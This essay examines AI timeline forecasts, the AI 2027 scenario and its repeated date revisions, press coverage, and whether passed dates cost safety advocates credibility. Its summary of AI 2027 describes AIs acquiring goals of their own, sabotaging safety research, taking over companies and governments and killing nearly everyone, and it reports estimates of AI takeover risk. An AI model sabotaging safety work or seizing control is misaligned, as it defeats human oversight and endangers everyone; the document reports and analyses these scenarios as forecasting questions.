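# Communicating AI timelines and the credibility risk of passing dates

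## What is an AI timeline, and what does it mean for its date to pass?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a milestone, which can be a stated level of capability or an event. Researchers, company heads, professional forecasters and campaigners all publish timelines, and they disagree by decades. The usual milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across all or nearly all cognitive work, though forecasters seldom define it the same way. Some instead forecast superintelligence (AI much better than people at almost everything) or an AI takeover, after which AI systems rather than people decide what happens on Earth.

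Timelines matter because preparation takes time. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, has described the earlier debate. People who thought advanced AI might be 10 or 20 years off wanted to start at once on safety research, international agreement and better security at AI companies, since that work could take years or decades. Their opponents saw no evidence that it would come within 30 years or so, and preferred to work on present harms such as bias and surveillance. Toner recalls an 8,500-word post from 2016 arguing that there was a greater than 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036. In 2026 the head of a leading AI laboratory talks about 2028 or 2029, which is soon enough that both the forecaster and the critics will be around when the date passes.

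### One forecast, several years

Careful forecasters usually think in terms of an arrival distribution rather than a single year. The distribution gives a probability for each possible year of arrival, and for never. The invented example below shows what a forecaster might have written at the start of 2025, with AGI as the milestone.

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the year's end | Chance that it has not |
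|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2% | 2% | 98% |
| 2026 | 8% | 10% | 90% |
| 2027 | 18% | 28% | 72% |
| 2028 | 15% | 43% | 57% |
| 2029 | 11% | 54% | 46% |
| 2030 | 8% | 62% | 38% |
| Later or never | 38% | | |

The modal year, the single most likely one, is 2027, assuming that the last 38% is spread over many years, none of them above 18%. The median year, by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance of arrival, is 2029, because the running total is 43% at the end of 2028 and 54% at the end of 2029. The forecaster can consistently call 2027 the most likely year for AGI and give a 72% chance that 2027 will end without it, because the probability is spread over many years.

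The mode comes before the median here because the distribution has a long right tail. The probability climbs fairly quickly to a peak and then declines over decades. Most AI timelines have this shape. One reason is that AGI cannot arrive in the past, so if a forecaster expects it soon, it can arrive at most a few years earlier than expected but any number of years later. Another is that the speed of progress is uncertain, and halving the speed delays the date more than doubling it advances the date. If the remaining work would take four years at the present pace, doubling the pace brings the date forward by two years, while halving it pushes the date back by four. Obstacles such as a missing idea or a deliberate slowdown might also stop progress for a long while or for good.

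Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, published a forecast of this kind as early as 2009. According to Aigazine's *AGI probability forecast from 2009 points to 2028 timeline*, his most likely date was around the mid-2020s, while his expected value, the average over all the possibilities, was closer to 2028. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) made a forecast of the same kind in *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of how superhuman AI might arrive. Seven months after publication, they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal (most likely) year and that their medians were "somewhat longer".

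### Who gives dates in late 2026

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, now expects AGI within two to three years. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*, reporting on a *Wall Street Journal* profile from October, puts that at roughly 2028 or 2029. Hassabis sets a high bar for AGI, which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. One test he has proposed is to train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

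His predicted dates have moved within the year. In April, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), he saw a very good chance of AGI within five years, and in June he spoke of three to five years, give or take one at most. In May, Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reported that he expected AGI around 2030, with 2029 as a possibility. Kanchwala notes that outlets disagree about his earlier figures, so exactly how his forecast changed is uncertain, but going by these reports, his expected date moved a year or two earlier in about six months.

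Legg distinguishes minimal AGI from full AGI in an interview covered by The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Minimal AGI can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. Full AGI can do everything human minds have managed, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. He gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after it. Hassabis's AGI looks much more like Legg's full version than his minimal one. If Legg still holds to those figures, two DeepMind co-founders have forecasts some years apart for much the same milestone, even though news reports associate both with 2028.

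The longest timelines come from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

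Those medians are easy to misquote because they leave out the 20% chance that the panel does not recognise AGI this century. With that chance included, the year by which the typical expert gives AGI even odds is later than 2050 but before 2065. The same people gave far earlier years for a smaller milestone, when a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert answered 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028.

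Hassabis expects AGI some twenty years sooner than the panel does, mostly, it seems, because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Their different definitions explain only part of the gap. The panel's AGI has to be on sale, affordable and good at every desk job. Hassabis sets no such conditions, but his AGI must have every human cognitive ability, which is hardly easier to achieve. The timing of the survey may also explain a little of the gap, since the panel answered in April and May, before an eventful summer and autumn.

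Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, forecasts a different event. Opening the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (quoted in *Driverless*, Wells 2026). By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots", and that a person would be as helpless to stop them as to stop the US military. He called the chance over three years "something like a coin flip" if development runs as fast as possible, and he hopes governments will reduce it by slowing development down. He placed much of the risk late in that period but saw "meaningful risk" within six to twelve months.

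A week later, in the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he judged the risk of takeover over the next year to be nearer 10% than 1%, and significantly more than 10% if developers press ahead without precautions that would slow them. He gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. The last two forecasts are conditional and apply only if their stated conditions hold.

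Some people think AGI is already here. When OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that AGI had arrived. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) contrasts their remarks with OpenAI's own charter, which defines AGI as autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Toby Walsh, an AI scientist at the University of New South Wales, said he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called AGI a "very poorly defined" term. Unless a forecaster specifies what would count as AGI, a forecast of "AGI by 2028" can come true for one reader and fail for another on the same evidence.

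### What reaches the headline

Headlines have room for about one number, and editors tend to pick the earliest date. Hassabis's "two to three years" became "dès 2028" (as early as 2028) in the headline of 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026), although the article also gave 2029 as a possibility. When he gave an earlier estimate on the 20VC podcast, he first said that he had a probability distribution around the timings. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* quoted the second half of that sentence, which gave a "very good chance" of AGI within five years.

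Christiano's figures also lost detail in coverage. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, wrote of a "three-year alarm bell". Patel's episode title is "We could be 12 months away from AIs that can overthrow the government", where "could" is accurate but the one-in-three chance is missing. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, kept the probability in the headline and gave the conditions in the article. 澎湃新闻 also fitted both of Hassabis's ranges, old and new, into its headline, so headlines can keep this kind of detail.

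Researchers, like journalists, can also leave out nuance when they present their own work. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), the forecasting company Good Judgment objected that the Forecasting Research Institute's blog post about a survey of forecasters had left out nuance that was in the institute's full report. The scenario itself has 2027 in its title.

### When people call a date failed

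A passed date is a publicly named year or day that ends without the forecast event happening. Critics call such dates failed, but they use the word for situations that have little in common.

Sometimes a forecaster calls an event likely, or promises it, and it does not happen. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects such cases. By early September 2026 it had settled five forecasts and marked four as missed, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. A miss like that counts against the forecaster, especially if the claim was confident. The tally proves little about AI forecasting in general, because the site aims to log the "loudest" predictions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a wider range of forecasts with 18 months of progress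 and found that most had predicted slower progress than occurred.

In other cases, the forecaster never thought the event likely by that date. One forecast that readers debated on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, defined AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gave it a 25% chance by 2027. If no such AI exists by then, the outcome the forecaster considered three times as likely will have occurred. Similarly, if November 2027 arrives with neither superintelligence nor a takeover, that will be the outcome Christiano considered more likely, whatever people remember of the episode title. It wouldn't prove his estimates right, though, because someone who had put the takeover risk at 1% or zero would have seen the same outcome. Judging whether a forecaster's 10% estimates are accurate takes many forecasts.

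Some forecasters change their date before it comes, so no date has passed and no prediction has yet failed. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) follows several named forecasters and shows that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the people behind *AI 2027*, moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Kokotajlo's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) is subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" The year 2027 has not begun as of December 2026, so nobody can yet count a forecast for that year as a failure or a success.

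A forecaster's median can move without a change of mind. Suppose that by the end of 2026 the invented forecaster has learned only that AGI has not arrived. The 10% they gave to 2025 and 2026 no longer applies, so they scale the remaining 90% up to 100%. The chance for 2027 rises from 18% to 20%. But the chance of AGI by the end of 2029 falls from 54% to about 49%, so the median year moves from 2029 to 2030. Someone who follows only the medians sees a predicted date that keeps slipping, though the forecaster has only redone the arithmetic.

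### Two ways to go wrong

Someone who holds such a distribution still has to decide what to say in public, and can err in either direction.

One risk is that a warning will be too weak to prompt action. A careful account of medians and tails may persuade nobody, and if AI then arrives early, governments will have prepared too little. Hassabis told Axios that he had chosen his words to provoke more urgency. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that part of the motive for *AI 2027* was to "sort of wake up the world". A warning without a year has no date to miss, but it is hard to plan around. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Christiano spoke of a possible loss of control "in the very near term". A minister who read that would not have known whether to act this year or this decade.

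The other risk is being discredited later. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, already portrays the people who make near-term predictions as an insular subculture, "just saying increasingly small numbers to each other". Each named year that passes without AGI would look like more evidence for that criticism, even if the forecaster had thought AGI was unlikely to arrive that year. The public may then ignore the next warning, even if it is right.

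## What happened to the 2027 date in the AI 2027 scenario?

*AI 2027* came out on 3 April 2025. Its authors have publicly revised their forecasts several times since then, first moving away from the year in the title and then back to it.

Five people wrote the scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the project. Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting initiative, specialised in the timelines. Thomas Larsen, an AI safety researcher, drafted much of the story, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard computer science student, forecast computing power and security. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. The team says it aimed to predict accurately and denies that the story is a recommendation. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

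### The story and its dates

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. In 2025 its AI agents are impressive but unreliable. By early 2026 they have made AI software progress 1.5 times as fast as it would be with people alone. In early 2027 they come close to doing all of the company's coding, and China steals the leading model. Each improved AI then does better research into building the next one, and this loop (an "intelligence explosion") takes OpenBrain from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year, by December 2027. The AIs also acquire goals of their own. Staff notice signs that the AIs are sabotaging safety research, somebody leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*, and a joint company and government committee votes on whether to slow down.

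AI 2027 has two endings. If the committee votes to race on, AIs end up running companies and governments, fill the world with robot factories, and kill nearly everyone with a bioweapon in 2030. If it votes to slow down, the company switches to a safer way of building AI and narrowly keeps control. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland agreed that he and his coauthors had thought the race ending more likely. They included the other partly because a single ending might have made them look more confident than they were.

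The scenario has superintelligence arriving in 2027 and people dying in 2030. Lifland puts the point of no return at about the end of 2027, but 2028 and 2029 are fairly good years for most people in the story. If 2027 ends without superhuman AI, that would contradict the scenario, but the lack of a visible catastrophe by then would not.

### Why the title kept 2027

Kokotajlo's median year for AGI was 2027 when the team began drafting in early 2024, but it had moved to 2028 by publication. In the launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that the team kept the original date because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's single most likely year and because the date "would be annoying to change". Lifland similarly told AXRP that moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have meant rewriting a large part of the story.

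The other authors expected AGI later than Kokotajlo did. Lifland's median was 2031. Alexander wrote that he and other members of the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was roughly a one in five chance that events would move at least that quickly.

Anyone who read Alexander's post knew all this at launch, but the scenario's own front page didn't explain the difference between the team's modal year and their medians until 22 November 2025. The team said they added that explanation, in the note described earlier, to prevent misunderstandings. Lifland now thinks the name was one reason readers focused on timelines more than the team had expected. Some fixated on 2027 exactly, or were annoyed to find that it wasn't the median. He doesn't entirely regret the name, because he thinks many readers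 came away with the correct impression that AGI could arrive soon.

### The criticism of the timelines model

AI 2027 came with a forecasting model, which a computational physicist writing as titotal criticised in detail in mid-2025. One half of the model extrapolated the "time horizon" measured by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. The time horizon is the length of task, judged by how long it takes a human expert, that an AI completes at a given success rate. It had been doubling every few months, and the modellers estimated when it would be long enough for a superhuman coder, an AI that does an AI researcher's coding much faster and more cheaply than a person.

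Lifland gave a 45% chance that the horizon would grow exponentially, with every doubling taking equally long, and another 45% that it would grow faster than that. In the faster version each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. titotal worked out what this implies. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the time needed for *n* doublings is

*t* = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

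If the horizon starts at 15 minutes, ten doublings take about 29 months and bring it to 256 hours. Ten more take only another ten months and bring it to about 262,000 hours, more than a century of full-time work. Any number of doublings takes less than 45 months in total, so the horizon becomes infinite by then, whatever its starting value and however long a horizon a superhuman coder needs. When a Reddit user started the simulation at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the most likely arrival date was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

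Much of the result therefore depended on the shape of the curve and on the 10%, which the modellers had chosen by judgement and at first entered without any uncertainty. titotal also found that one of their arguments for a faster curve actually supported a slower one, and that a graph they had circulated did not match the model's output.

Lifland defends the faster curve by arguing that AI will eventually be better than people at tasks of any length, so the horizon must at some point become infinite, and exponential growth would never make it infinite. He also thinks an AI that could do a hundred-year task would need few new skills to do a five-hundred-year one. I don't think either argument establishes a date, and Lifland told AXRP that the difficulty of setting the curve's shape is one of the method's two biggest limitations.

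Kokotajlo and Lifland paid titotal a $500 bounty, dropped the faulty argument and apologised for the graph. They kept their main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. Their updated model had medians of 2029 and 2030, depending on whose estimates were used, and still gave about a 25% to 40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. Lifland moved his AGI median to 2033 that July, partly because of the corrections.

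titotal's critique is strong evidence against trusting the model for a precise date. It is weaker evidence against 2027 as a possibility, because the date did not come from the model in the first place. Kokotajlo had held a 2027 median since December 2022, and the work on the model was part of what moved him to 2028.

### How far the medians moved

Kokotajlo and Lifland later collected their past median forecasts for when AGI would arrive. In recent years they have used AGI to mean top-expert-dominating AI, which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

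| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's AGI median | Lifland's AGI median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | no record |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | no record |
| November 2020 | 2030 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 (August) | 2060 |
| Early 2022 | 2029 | – |
| July 2022 | – | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | – |
| November 2023 | 2027 | – |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| February 2024 | 2027 | – |
| Mid-2024 | – | 2035 |
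| December 2024 | – | 2032 |
| January 2025 | 2027 | – |
| February 2025 | 2028 | – |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July 2025 | – | 2033 |
| August 2025 | end of 2029 | – |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The early entries are rough. The 2070 date is a guess at the median implied by Kokotajlo's 2018 estimate of a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040. His November 2020 figure was for a "point of no return" rather than AGI, and his November 2023 figure was for the automation of nearly all remote jobs. The rows show how his thinking changed, but they don't all forecast the same event.

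By far the largest changes to the forecasts came before the scenario was published, and they made the dates earlier. After publication, between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved about two and a half years later and Lifland's about three and a half, counting a forecast that gives only a year as the middle of that year.

The date slipped partly because the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, built a new model. *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full coding automation about three to five years later than the old model had, in large part because the modellers now expected AI to speed up AI research less before coding was fully automated.

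### How newspapers reported a larger delay

In January 2026 several newspapers reported on the new model. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". It said he and his co-authors now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s "as opposed to 2027", with superintelligence in 2034. The *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* made similar comparisons.

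The 2027 date in these comparisons was the old modal year, the single year judged most likely. The new dates came from running the model with median values for its inputs, which gives something much closer to a median. The same comparison would show a two-year delay for the invented forecaster in the previous section, even though that forecaster hadn't changed their mind.

Reporters also attributed Lifland's new dates to Kokotajlo, who is better known and expects AI to advance faster. The model's website opened with Lifland's estimates because he was the model's first author, and a label beside the graphs identified them as his. The relevant milestone for coding is the automated coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Lifland's median estimate for that milestone was early 2032, while Kokotajlo's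 was late 2029.

The delay is smaller when the same statistic is compared over time. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. Lifland told AXRP that the modal year for both him and Kokotajlo was still around 2028 or 2029, only a year or two later than the year in the title.

Still, the delay was real. The new model put coding automation years later than the old one, and the Irish Examiner quoted Kokotajlo's remark that the team's timelines had been longer than 2027 from the start and were now "a bit longer still". The authors called the newspapers' comparison wrong but admitted that it was an easy mistake, since they had not displayed their old medians or their new modal year very prominently. The year in the title was much easier for reporters to see than the old medians. The authors changed the website to open with Kokotajlo's estimates.

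### Grading the scenario against events

A month later, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) checked the date another way, by comparing the pace of real progress with the scenario's. Lifland and Kokotajlo gave each numerical prediction for 2025 a multiplier, where 1 meant that progress had kept pace with the scenario and 0.5 meant that it had gone half as fast. They combined the multipliers and concluded that progress was running at roughly 65% of the predicted pace.

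That figure depends on how they combined the multipliers. Averaging over categories of prediction gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they thought this was a worse indicator.

The single results vary a good deal:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, they had predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%.
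- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion they had predicted.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion by October 2025, where the scenario had valuations of that size in June.
- METR's coding time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of their April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the faulty graph.

A critic on the blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. The whole scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research, and by the authors' own estimate that speed-up had reached only 17% of the predicted level. One of the authors replied that AI companies' revenue, which does reflect practical usefulness, had since exceeded the scenario's prediction. The reply has some merit, but a company can earn a great deal from AI that does little to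 speed up research.

At 65% of the scenario's pace, the story's progression from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and research staff, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that it would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030. By July 2026, they had raised their estimate of the pace to about 75% based on newer data.

In August they put it at 70% to 90%, depending on the metrics and the method of averaging. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also lists failures. The scenario had the Chinese government consolidating the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but the authors saw no sign of that. They had also been too optimistic about the leading companies' security, and their largest numerical error was in predicting how prominent AI would become in a public survey. They graded their own predictions, which is a reason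 for caution, but they published the predictions and results in a spreadsheet for others to check.

### The forecasts move earlier again

The medians began to fall in April 2026. The table below gives only the forecasts for an automated coder, because the authors published a comparable figure for it each time. Brendan Halstead, a co-author of the updates, first gave his own forecast in August.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
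|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

In the April update, Kokotajlo and his co-authors attributed the change mainly to faster progress in coding. They had previously estimated that METR's time horizon was doubling every 5.5 months. With new data, Kokotajlo cut this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 4.6, also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. Median forecasts for top-expert-dominating AI also moved about a year and a half earlier.

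By August the team had less confidence in forecasting from the time horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the method had "huge weaknesses", including that nobody knows what horizon corresponds to an automated coder and that people disagree about how sharply the curve bends. titotal had argued the second point a year earlier.

They added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. For the simplest version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers at AI companies twice as fast, that the gain over working without AI was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain, which is the speed-up minus one, therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21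 months, which gives a date of May 2028. The full model gives an earlier date because it also accounts for AI speeding up its own development.

All three methods gave similar dates, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. But they acknowledged that they might have leaned towards their existing views when choosing the inputs, which would make the agreement less meaningful. Lifland's forecast also had a very wide spread, with a 10% chance that an automated coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would not arrive until after October 2070.

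The August update also changed what the dates meant. From then on, the authors forecast what would happen if development went as fast as was technically feasible, without, for example, a government slowing it down. They had not made this clear before, and some of them had assumed different things. A small part of the difference between older and newer dates may therefore come from the new condition rather than from news about AI.

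### What METR's November estimate changed

On 5 November 2026, METR published a study of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data on models, computing power and staffing and interviewing roughly 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

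Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculated that, if METR was right, AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it had historically. On this measure, the real world was five months ahead of the scenario. In February they had thought AI's contribution to research was far behind schedule.

Their own model had made this look very unlikely. In forecasts published less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November 2026. They concluded that the model was probably wrong, though the result could have been chance. They looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion.

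All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development much. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. Before the revision, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The authors give top-expert-dominating AI, a higher bar, a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

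They reached these forecasts in several ways. In one, they extended the recent rise in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to investigate, in a straight line, which gave July or September 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. In another, they extended the productivity gains reported by staff, which gave mid-2028. They also ran their full model and kept only the runs that matched METR's figure for November. The median of those runs was February 2027, and it moved later when they also required a match with a lower estimate for May. The results roughly agree, but the methods share a good deal of evidence, much of it from one company. The authors say that METR's report influenced them more than any other source.

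Much therefore depends on how good METR's estimate is. Lorica notes that the acceleration could be from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, which may not be representative of research as a whole. Outsiders also cannot fully check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. If the true acceleration is near the bottom of the range, the main reason for returning to 2027 largely disappears.

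The authors acknowledged that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions. The post's full title, which continues "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", is less cautious. As before, the year is in the title and the probabilities are further down. But this time they think a superhuman AI researcher is more likely than not to arrive in that year, so a 2027 without one would count against them more than it would have in April 2025. The forecast would not have failed, however, if none arrived because AI companies had paused or substantially slowed development, as the post urges them to do.

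## Did slipping dates cost AI safety advocates credibility?

Many people who work on AI safety worry that short timelines will damage their reputation. The best test so far ran from August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, to early 2026, when newspapers published stories about a delayed doomsday. During those months, officials and commentators said the forecasts had failed, although 2027 had not yet begun.

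### GPT-5 and the White House

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 after promoting it heavily. Sam Altman had compared it to a "PhD-level expert" in every topic and said it made him feel "useless relative to the AI". Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, a newsletter post introducing interviews for *MIT Technology Review*, reports that the model achieved state-of-the-art benchmark scores but that technical bugs and the sudden removal of older models overshadowed them. Many users thought it was a step backward. Roytburg (2025) reported in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* that complaints about the model's colder personality forced OpenAI to bring back the older GPT-4o.

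Two days after the release, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and crypto, wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong", according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). ("Doomer" is a mocking name for someone who thinks advanced AI could be catastrophic.) Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprinted the whole post and endorsed it. Sacks argued that the doomers had predicted a "rapid take-off", in which the leading AI improves itself, leaves its rivals behind and quickly becomes a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he said, the leading models had similar benchmark scores, companies kept overtaking each other, and each model was developing its own specialities. He called predictions of mass job loss "as overhyped as AGI itself", but added that the race was moving fast, "so this could change".

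Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, called the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

Sacks had a reasonable point about competition. If one company's AI had been rapidly improving itself in the summer of 2025, its rivals would have struggled to keep up. But AI 2027, the best-known short timeline, did not predict such rapid self-improvement until 2027. Both people who believed the scenario and people who thought it absurd would have expected August 2025 to look roughly as it did.

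Whether Krishnan was right depends on what he meant by "imminent". A disappointing flagship model is decent evidence against AGI arriving within a few months, but much weaker evidence about the next three or five years, especially since GPT-5 was roughly on trend. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* argued that OpenAI should have saved the name for a bigger advance, and warned that policymakers would now believe in a slowdown and feel less urgency about preparing. If so, OpenAI's choice of name did more to discredit short timelines than any missed date.

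One prediction did miss its date around then. In March 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, but by September the share across the industry was far lower. Sacks's post doesn't mention this prediction, which was about how quickly programmers would adopt AI rather than when AGI would arrive.

The story resurfaced in November, when Kokotajlo said that his forecast was now around 2030. Gary Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, wrote that Krishnan was angry at having been misled. In January, with 2027 still a year away, articles exaggerated the delay and treated a changed forecast as a failed prediction. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists one from *Inc* whose headline claimed that an expert had "Predicted AI Would End Humanity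 in 2027", three years earlier than in the scenario.

### What safety advocates feared

In December 2025, *MIT Technology Review* published a selection from interviews with 20 AI safety researchers and campaigners about how the movement saw its position. According to Obsolete, most said their timelines had lengthened slightly in the previous year, and some were relieved. "Thank God we have more time," said the researcher Jeffrey Ladish. But they were also frustrated that people in power were treating the delay as a reason to do less.

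Helen Toner expected a boy-who-cried-wolf moment when the 2027 forecasts did not come true. She thought it would also hurt people who worried about AI safety but had never predicted short timelines. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Montreal, feared that if 2027 arrived and life looked ordinary, people would conclude the whole worldview was false.

Kokotajlo replied that his team had expected critics like these and still thought a specific forecast was worth making. He called the White House advisers' posts "deranged and/or dishonest".

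His reply partly answers Krueger, because a group can reasonably decide that a concrete forecast is worth some mockery later. It doesn't really answer Toner, who was concerned about people who had no say in that decision. Both fears were predictions about how the public would react to a quiet 2027, so they aren't evidence that the damage has occurred.

Other interviewees were less worried. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, thought the biggest change of recent years was that people "who are hard to dismiss" were now saying AI is dangerous. He cited Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Stuart Russell said the case "isn't about imminence", a reply discussed in a later section.

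### How one group's date becomes everyone's

When a predicted year passes, scientists who never named one can lose credibility too, probably because most people don't keep track of individual forecasters. An official may know only that "doomers" think AI could kill everyone, and so assume that all of them believe whatever the most memorable one has said. A vivid story with a year in its title is easier to remember and check than a probability distribution. When the year passes or the forecast changes, the official trusts the whole group less.

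Sacks's post fits this account. He named no forecaster and gave no forecast date, referring only to "the Doomer narratives", as if everyone worried about AI had predicted the same thing. He described that prediction as a rapid take-off that leaves one AI far ahead of the rest. But someone can think advanced AI is dangerous without expecting such a take-off, or without expecting it soon.

When one AI safety researcher's forecast is badly wrong, it is fair to scrutinize other researchers' forecasts more closely, because they read each other's work and rely on many of the same measurements. But a researcher who expects dangerous AI in the 2040s also expects an uneventful 2027. If 2027 is uneventful, that researcher has been right so far and should gain credibility compared with people who expected something dramatic.

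Spillover also gives forecasters a bad incentive. The group that publishes a near date gets most of the attention, but everyone with similar worries shares the loss of credibility if the date passes. A group that considers only its own interests will therefore publish near dates more often than is good for the field.

The benefits of a forecast can also spread to other advocates. Marcus complained that Vice President JD Vance had mentioned AI 2027 by name and that ideas from it had reached Washington. That attention may have helped people with longer timelines get heard. It's hard to say whether the field has gained or lost overall, because nobody has measured either effect.

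### Had they cried wolf before?

Critics were accusing AI safety advocates of false alarms before AI 2027 came out. At a *New York Times* conference in December 2024, the columnist Kevin Roose described "a crying wolf problem among AI safety advocates". He said people were starting to discount the warnings because companies kept releasing new systems and the world had not ended.

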